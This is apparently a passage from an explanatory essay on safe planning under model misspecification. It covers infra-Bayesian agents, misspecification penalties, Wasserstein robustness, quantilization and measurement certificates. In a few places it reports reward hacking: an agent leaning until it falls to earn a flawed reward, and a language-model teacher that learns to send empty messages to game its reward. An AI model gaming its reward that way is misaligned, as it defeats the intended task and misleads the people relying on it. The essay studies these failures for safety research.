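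A set of hypotheses is learnable if some policy, given enough time, does almost as well under each hypothesis as an agent that knew from the start which one to rely on. This requirement excludes many traps, which are actions with irreversible consequences. *Performance guarantees* gives an example with two hypotheses. Under one, a certain first move leads to the best outcome forever, and any other move leads to the worst. Under the other, the results are swapped. No policy does well under both, and the agent can't experiment first. According to the post, neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of such cases. This is a serious limitation for a planner meant mainly to avoid catastrophes. Cohen and Hutter's agent handles traps by asking its mentor, but its guarantee assumes realizability.

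Even when the guarantee applies, it covers the agent's total utility, not each decision. The post illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the burn reduces utility by 1 and other events can reduce it by up to 10 a day. An agent that avoids the stove is sure to lose no more than 10 a day. If other events reduce utility by only 2 one day, an agent that touches the stove loses 3, which still satisfies the guarantee. So on days that go better than the worst case its hypotheses allow, the guarantee doesn't stop the agent from touching a stove it knows is hot.

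More detailed hypotheses reduce this problem, even if they are inexact. Suppose the observations are bad at every square-free position (one whose number is not divisible by any square above 1) and good elsewhere, so about 61 per cent are bad. Each bad observation gives a loss of 1, and a defect makes the agent take an action that adds another loss of 1 whenever it observes this pattern. A classical learner whose models all have finitely many states assigns the pattern almost no probability, so the defect hardly affects its expected performance.

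Suppose the agent now has a hypothesis that fixes every fourth and every ninth observation as good and leaves the rest open. Without the defect, its average loss in the worst case is two thirds, because two thirds of the positions are open. With the defect, it loses about 1.61 per turn on the square-free pattern, which also satisfies the hypothesis. An agent that does nearly as well as possible under this hypothesis therefore can't have the defect. The post expresses the hope that a manageable number of such approximate hypotheses could cover the environments an agent is likely to meet. It describes the guarantees that researchers can currently prove as "pretty weak", though better than those of classical theory.

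### Tests of an infra-Bayesian agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for simple choices with finitely many outcomes. In an initial test, the agent behaved just like an ordinary Bayesian one when given a single exact prior.

The next test gave the agent two options whose chances of giving a reward of 1 could change at every step. The agent knew only that the first chance lay between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second option, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret can't exceed 0.3 per step, while an agent that always chooses the first option can have a regret of 0.5 per step. Each classical agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme case. The paper acknowledges that a classical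 agent with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also have chosen the second option.

The most informative experiment involved a trap. One option gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other gave the same reward with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the first option also carried a chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assumed the worst about whether the world was safe or risky, while each Bayesian agent started with a fixed probability that it was risky. The table shows results for agents that always took the option with the highest estimated value.

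| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent didn't need a good prior to avoid the large losses that a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior suffered. But when nearly all worlds were safe, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the well-informed Bayesian.

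None of these tests clearly put the truth outside every hypothesis the agent held. In the test with changing chances, the true values stayed within the limits the agent knew. Every world in the trap experiment was either safe or risky, and the agent had hypotheses for both. In the test based on Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box according to what it expects the agent to choose, the agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The paper doesn't state whether the true chances in the initial comparison were among those the agents considered, but that test only checked whether two agents behaved alike.

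The experiments therefore show that the infra-Bayesian agent is robust to a wrong prior when it has the right hypotheses, but not that it is robust when hypotheses are missing. An agent with hypotheses only for safe worlds, infra-Bayesian or not, would have no reason to avoid the trap before its first catastrophe.

### A penalty for fearing that every model is wrong

Economists have developed another approach, which keeps exact models but doesn't fully trust them. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021) describe a decision maker who has a set Q of models and fears that none is correct. The decision maker also considers distributions outside Q, but gives them less influence the further they are from the nearest model. A plan's score is

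V(a) = min over all p of { E_p[U(a)] + λ · min over q in Q of D(p‖q) }.

Here p can be any distribution, D(p‖q) measures how far it departs from model q, and λ sets how heavily departures are penalised. A pessimistic p lowers the expected utility, but the second term grows as p moves away from the models. A low λ penalises departures lightly and so represents a strong fear that the models are wrong. If λ is infinite, only the models count, and the criterion becomes the maximin rule.

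Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues accordingly call maximin "misspecification neutral". If every model gives one plan at least as high an expected utility as a second, a maximin planner never strictly prefers the second. The planner is cautious about which model is right, but it trusts the models completely when they all rank two plans the same way, and those are the cases where errors shared by all the models do damage.

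The most tractable version measures distance by relative entropy, the measure that Bengio and colleagues used for a theory's distance from the truth. The score then has a simple form:

V(a) = min over q in Q of −λ · log E_q[exp(−U(a)/λ)].

Take a single model, a λ of 10, and a plan worth 10 normally and −100 in a catastrophe. If the model gives the catastrophe a probability of 0.001, the plan's expected utility is 9.89. Its score is

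−10 · log(0.999 · e^(−1) + 0.001 · e^10) ≈ −31.

The score is so low because the worst p multiplies the odds of a catastrophe by e^11, or about 60,000. Odds of 1 to 999 become about 60 to 1, a probability of 98 per cent. The expected utility under this p is about −98, and the penalty for departing from the model adds back 67.

If the model gives the catastrophe a probability of zero, multiplying the odds by 60,000 changes nothing, and the score stays at 10.

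| Probability of catastrophe under the model | Expected utility | Score with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.89 | −31.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.99 | −9.4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10.00 | 5.3 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10.00 | 9.4 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |

With several models, a plan's score is the lowest that any of them gives it. If one model gives the catastrophe a probability of 0.001, the plan scores −31, even if all the others exclude the catastrophe. But the criterion can't account for a risk that every model leaves out, so if they all exclude the catastrophe, the plan keeps its score of 10, whatever the true probability is.

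The penalty can lead to a worse choice than maximin. Suppose the planner must choose between the plan with the one-in-a-thousand risk, which every model predicts correctly, and a second plan that is normally worth 5. The second plan has a true catastrophe risk of 20 per cent, which every model puts at zero, so its true expected utility is −16. The maximin rule compares 9.89 with 5 and picks the first plan. The penalised rule compares −31 with 5 and picks the second. The penalty lowers the score of the plan whose risk the models predict but not the other, much as the worst-case rule lowers the score of a plan the models disagree about. In other cases the penalty would steer the planner away from a plan that really is dangerous, so the result depends on whether the models tend to predict risk for the plans that are actually dangerous.

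A distance based on squared differences has the same weakness as relative entropy. For the first plan, it gives a score equal to expected utility minus variance divided by 2λ. This penalty is much milder, so the score is 9.29 instead of −31. A plan whose outcome is certain under every model has no variance and therefore receives no penalty. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues build this limitation into an axiom, which requires the decision maker to treat two plans as equally good if they are almost surely identical under every model. A plan with a hidden catastrophe and the same plan without it meet this condition whenever all the models exclude the catastrophe.

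Designers might try to avoid zeros by adding a small probability of catastrophe to every plan under every model. With an extra probability of 1 in 10,000, the two plans would score about −32 and −10, so the planner would still pick the second, dangerous plan. To change the choice, they would need to add more to that plan than to the first, which requires some idea of where the models are wrong.

### Distances that can reach excluded outcomes

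Some distances remain finite even when p gives weight to an outcome that every model excludes. One is total variation, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. If a planner takes the worst case over every p within 1 per cent of a model, then 1 per cent of the probability can move to a catastrophe, worth −100, that the model excludes. A plan that the model values at 10 for certain then drops to 8.9. Every other plan with that valuation drops to 8.9 too, so the planner still can't tell which of them is dangerous.

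The Wasserstein distance also depends on how far the probability moves. Suppose a ship's chart shows 1 metre of water to spare on a coastal route and 10 metres on an offshore one. Every model treats these depths as certain, and running aground is worth −100 on either route. The planner now takes the worst case over all distributions of depth within a fixed Wasserstein radius of the models. If the radius is 0.1 metres, up to 10 per cent of the probability can move by 1 metre, but only 1 per cent can move by 10 metres.

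| Radius, in metres | Coastal route, 1 metre to spare | Offshore route, 10 metres to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.9 | 9.89 |
| 0.1 | −1 | 8.9 |
| 1 | −100 | −1 |
| 10 | −100 | −100 |

Relative entropy would leave both routes at 10. The Wasserstein distance favours the route with the larger safety margin, although no model predicts danger on either. The distributions within the radius form an incomplete hypothesis, which states that the truth lies within that radius of some model. The guarantee therefore fails if the chart is wrong by more than the radius.

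A larger radius covers larger errors but makes the planner more cautious, until it rates both routes as disastrous. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) shows how quickly this caution can grow. In its example, a company chooses the site of a hub to minimise the average squared distance to customers whose locations it can predict only roughly. R is the radius of the smallest circle around all possible locations. Once the Wasserstein radius reaches 2R, the planner has to consider every distribution of customers over the area, and the prediction no longer affects the choice.

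Even a small radius can make the worst-case loss large. For a Wasserstein radius γ, the worst-case loss of the best site is at least R times the smaller of γ/2 and R. If γ is 1, this lower bound is 5 when R is 10 and 500 when R is 1,000. The worst case can put a small share of the customers very far away, and even a few of them add a lot to the loss because it uses squared distance. If the area has no limit, no site can guarantee a finite loss.

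Choosing the radius would be easier if predictions came with reliable limits on their error. Kurtz and van Parys point out that modern machine learning often gives accurate predictions whose only proven error limits are too loose to use. They propose a rule that doesn't require the designers to pick one radius in advance. For each radius in a range, the rule compares a decision's worst-case loss with the lowest worst-case loss any decision could achieve, and it limits the difference across the whole range.

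They still have to decide which outcomes to include and how to measure the distance between them. In the shipping example, the distance covers only errors in water depth, so at a radius of 0.1 metres the offshore route would score higher even if it passed through a minefield.

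## Limiting the search and measuring from outside

If strict selection is what makes shared errors dangerous, a planner that selects less strictly should run into fewer of them. For example, it could pick at random from the plans that look good instead of always taking the one that looks best.

### Drawing at random from the top plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule of this kind called quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each plan a probability, such as the chance that a person would choose it. It ranks the plans by predicted value, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and draws a plan at random from that part. If q is 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it gets closer to always choosing the highest-scoring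 plan the base distribution allows.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody can tell whether a particular apple is rotten.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the proof that limits the harm. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a under the base and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Plans below the cut-off have a Q(a) of zero, and for the rest Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. Let h(a) be the harm from plan a, which is never negative. Multiplying by h(a) and adding up over all plans gives

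Σ Q(a) · h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · h(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base distribution's. The world models affect only the ranking, and this bound holds for every ranking, so it holds even if all the models are wrong or an adversary built them.

In the earlier example, 9,900 harmless plans and 5 harmful ones passed all the models. If the base gives each plan the same probability, a random draw is harmful 0.05 per cent of the time, and the bound for a q of 0.01 is about 5 per cent. The calculation below is new and assumes, as before, that scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and that the harmful plans score two standard deviations higher on average.

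| How the plan is chosen | Upper bound on the chance of harm | Actual chance of harm | Average score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (q = 1) | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0 |
| q = 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.8 |
| q = 0.01 | 5% | 1.9% | 2.7 |
| q = 0.001 | 50% | 7% | 3.4 |
| Highest score | none | 17% | 3.9 |

With a q of 0.01, the planner draws from the top 99 plans, which include an average of 1.85 of the five harmful plans. The 5 per cent bound would be reached only if all five were in the top 99.

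The quantilizer's risk also stays the same when the search covers more plans. With a hundred times as many plans of each kind, the chance of harm from choosing the highest-scoring plan rises to 65 per cent, but the top 1 per cent still contains the same proportion of harmful plans.

Checking plans against several models makes the bound more useful. Of the original 10,000 plans, 100 were harmful, so without the check, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 would have a bound of 100 per cent, which is no protection. The check removes 95 of the harmful plans and lowers the bound to 5 per cent.

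### Objections to limiting the search

The bound can be trusted only as far as the base can. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from, and even a human base needs a track record. Showing that a base causes harm less than 0.05 per cent of the time takes about 6,000 harmless trials, by the earlier 3/n rule for tests without a failure.

A second drawback is that the planner gives up some benefit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that optimising less strongly restricts all of an agent's planning, and that the gains are unlikely to justify this restriction. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead an agent plans, which need not hurt performance over short periods.

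In the table, moving from the highest score to a q of 0.01 lowers the predicted benefit by about 1.2 standard deviations and the chance of harm by about 15 percentage points. If the predictions are otherwise accurate, the move is worthwhile when the harm is worse than losing about 8 standard deviations of benefit. DeepMind's objection is therefore strong for everyday tasks and much weaker where a mistake could be catastrophic.

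Repeated choices add to the risk. At 1.9 per cent per choice, the chance of at least one harmful plan in 20 choices is about 31 per cent. Some choices are also harmful only in combination. Suppose two ships collide if and only if both use a narrow strait on the same day, and under the base each does so 1 per cent of the time, independently. Under the base, they collide on average once in 10,000 days. If the strait is the highest-scoring route, and separate quantilizers with a q of 0.01 steer the two ships, both ships will use it and collide every day.

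Applying the same q to pairs of routes would keep the chance of a collision to 1 per cent or less. But treating a long series of choices as a single plan loses most of the improvement in score. If the scores of 100 choices are independent and normal, the top 1 per cent of series average 0.27 standard deviations above the mean per choice, compared with 2.7 when the planner makes each choice separately.

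Carey identifies a further weakness when plans can be better than the models predict as well as worse. Suppose half the base's plans have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. The base breaks even on average, but a quantilizer with a q of 0.5 loses 100 every time if the models rank the harmful half higher. The bound still holds, because the base's expected harm is 50 when the benefits are left out. But someone who knew only that the base breaks even would not know to expect this loss. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only imitating the base guarantees anything.

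Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the base and a flawed reward for the ranking. In the hopping task, the flawed reward was for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise it leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximising agents on all three tasks. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation on two, including the only one for which the theory gave a guarantee. On the hopping task, the quantilizer with a q of 0.01 did substantially better than imitation. The quantilizers had to learn from a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the rule in the proof.

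Carey notes that other researchers independently arrived at the same method for planning with a learned world model, where the ranking comes from the model's predictions. A worst-case planner would use the method in that setting.

### When the base is itself a prediction

For most tasks, nobody can write down the probability that a trusted person would choose each plan, so designers would have to learn it from data. Developers of language models already do something similar by training a model to predict human text, then using reinforcement learning to raise its reward while penalising its relative entropy from the original model. A quantilizer's relative entropy from its base is at most ln(1/q), or 4.6 for a q of 0.01. A relative entropy limit of 10 would let an agent always do something that the base does about once in 22,000 times.

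*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why a learned base can undermine such limits. A careful predictor must give some probability to actions it can't rule out. Suppose a captain would never enter a certain strait at night, but a predictor that has never observed the captain there gives this a 1 per cent chance. A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 would never enter the strait at night if its base were the captain, but it could do so every time if its base were the predictor.

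Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that includes every computable model of the person and gives shorter programs more weight. Each program that predicts the person's actions has a slightly longer counterpart that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts behaviour that earns nearly the highest possible reward. If the change takes 10 extra bits, the longer program starts with about a thousandth of the shorter one's weight. Demonstrations before the event can't reduce that ratio, because both programs predict them equally well.

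The twin in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof made their agent more cautious. Here, the longer program gives reward-maximising behaviour enough probability for an agent to amplify it with little penalty, even if the person would never behave that way. If the reward is flawed, that behaviour may be very harmful. More demonstrations help very little. As simple events occur, the simplest event that has not yet occurred becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

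Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The language model Mixtral generated the student's replies and also served as the agent's base model. The agent's relative entropy from the base model over a whole conversation could not exceed a limit of either 10 or 20.

The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages. These tended to produce empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its allowance early in the conversation, and staying silent after that used very little more. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps responding with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from real teachers than from the model of them. Another language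 model rated the original teacher above the trained one in 85 per cent of comparisons with the limit of 10 and 89 per cent with the limit of 20.

The result was bad but not catastrophic, and it supports only part of the theory. Silence was simple regardless of the reward it earned, so the experiment did not test whether nearly optimal policies are simple. The theorem also concerns a predictor that nobody can build.

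As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues apply the worst-case rule to the base. Their imitator considers a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with whatever remains, much as Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to its mentor. If the set includes a correct model of the person, no action gets a higher probability than the person would give it. The limit on relative entropy is then at least as strict as one based on the real person. The quantilizer's bound also holds again with the person as the base, because

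Q(a) ≤ (lowest predicted probability of a) / q ≤ (person's probability of a) / q.

This again assumes realizability, but for a model of one person's behaviour rather than of the whole world. If every included model gives a 1 per cent chance that the person would choose the strait at night, the lowest prediction is still 1 per cent. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to compute their imitator. They suggest that an ensemble might be a step towards it, but where catastrophes are possible, they are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

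### Two independent measurements of quality

Evidence about an error that all the models share has to come from outside the model set, whether or not the planner limits its search. But outside measurements also contain errors, which can be hard to distinguish from the models' errors.

Afrin and Shihab address this with two measurements of each answer's quality. Let e be the error in the judges' average score, and let m₁ and m₂ be the errors in the two measurements. Subtracting each measurement from the average score removes the true quality and leaves e − m₁ and e − m₂. The covariance of these two differences is

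Var(e) − Cov(e, m₁) − Cov(e, m₂) + Cov(m₁, m₂).

If all three errors are uncorrelated, only Var(e) remains, which is the quantity we want. Suppose its true value is 4 and measurement errors have a standard deviation of 3 unless stated otherwise.

| Measurements | Estimate of Var(e) |
|---|---|
| One, with errors unrelated to the judges' | 13 |
| Two, with all errors unrelated | 4 |
| Two, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other | 8.5 |
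| Two, one of which makes exactly the judges' errors | 0 |

A single measurement makes the judges look worse than they are, because its noise looks like an error that all the judges share. Two measurements with related errors have the same effect to a lesser degree. The dangerous case is when one measurement has the same blind spot as the judges, because the blind spot then disappears from the estimate, even if the other measurement is completely independent. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend measurements that work in different ways, such as an exact check of the answer and a judge from outside the panel. The shipping company could use a depth survey, but not an expert who relies on the same sea chart.

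Their certificate uses this estimate to calculate a limit on how much the judges overrate the chosen answer. It compares pairs of answers to the same question, so any constant error for that question cancels out. It then adds a margin for sampling error and adjusts the limit for the number of candidates. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, the estimate from two measurements stayed within 0.002 of that value, however noisy the measurements were.

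Afrin and Shihab tested the certificate on a real task, school mathematics problems, where it was valid but uninformative. Their two measurements were an exact check of the final answer and a separate reward model. With 80 pairs of answers, the estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the margin for sampling error was about 0.61. In all 855 settings they tried, the resulting limit was as large as the scoring scale allowed.

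The margin is about 36 times the size of the estimate, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Reducing it to the size of the estimate would therefore take nearly 1,300 times as many pairs, or roughly 100,000.

Even that many pairs might not give a useful limit, because a small variance does not rule out rare, large errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.017 could come from judges who overrate about 1.7 per cent of answers by a full point and rate the rest correctly. A search through 32 independent candidates would include at least one such overrated answer more than 40 per cent of the time.

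### Measuring the plans that the search reaches

Afrin and Shihab's certificate covers only candidates from the distribution they measured. A planner that searches for high scores mostly finds plans that are rare in that distribution, so measurements of typical plans provide little evidence about them.

Suppose the company can thoroughly check 80 of the 9,905 plans that passed its models, and the five harmful ones again score two standard deviations higher on average. Its chance of finding at least one harmful plan is 4 per cent if it checks 80 plans at random, and 83 per cent if it checks 80 of the 99 highest-scoring plans.

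Quantilization makes such checks easier because the planner draws from a known part of the distribution, and the company can draw test plans from the same part. Suppose the company wants to be 95 per cent confident that a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 chooses a harmful plan less than 1 per cent of the time. If it relies on the bound, it has to show that plans from the base distribution are harmful less than 0.01 per cent of the time, which takes about 30,000 harmless trials. If it instead tests plans drawn from the top 1 per cent, about 300 harmless results are enough. It still has to score about 30,000 plans to find those 300, but scoring a plan usually takes much less work than finding out what it would do.

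The results apply only to the base, models and q that the company tested. The company needs new measurements if it changes the models or starts improving its best plans step by step, because the search then reaches different plans. It also needs new measurements if it uses the old results to choose between plans, because the search can then select for errors in those results, as Hu and Tang's loops did.
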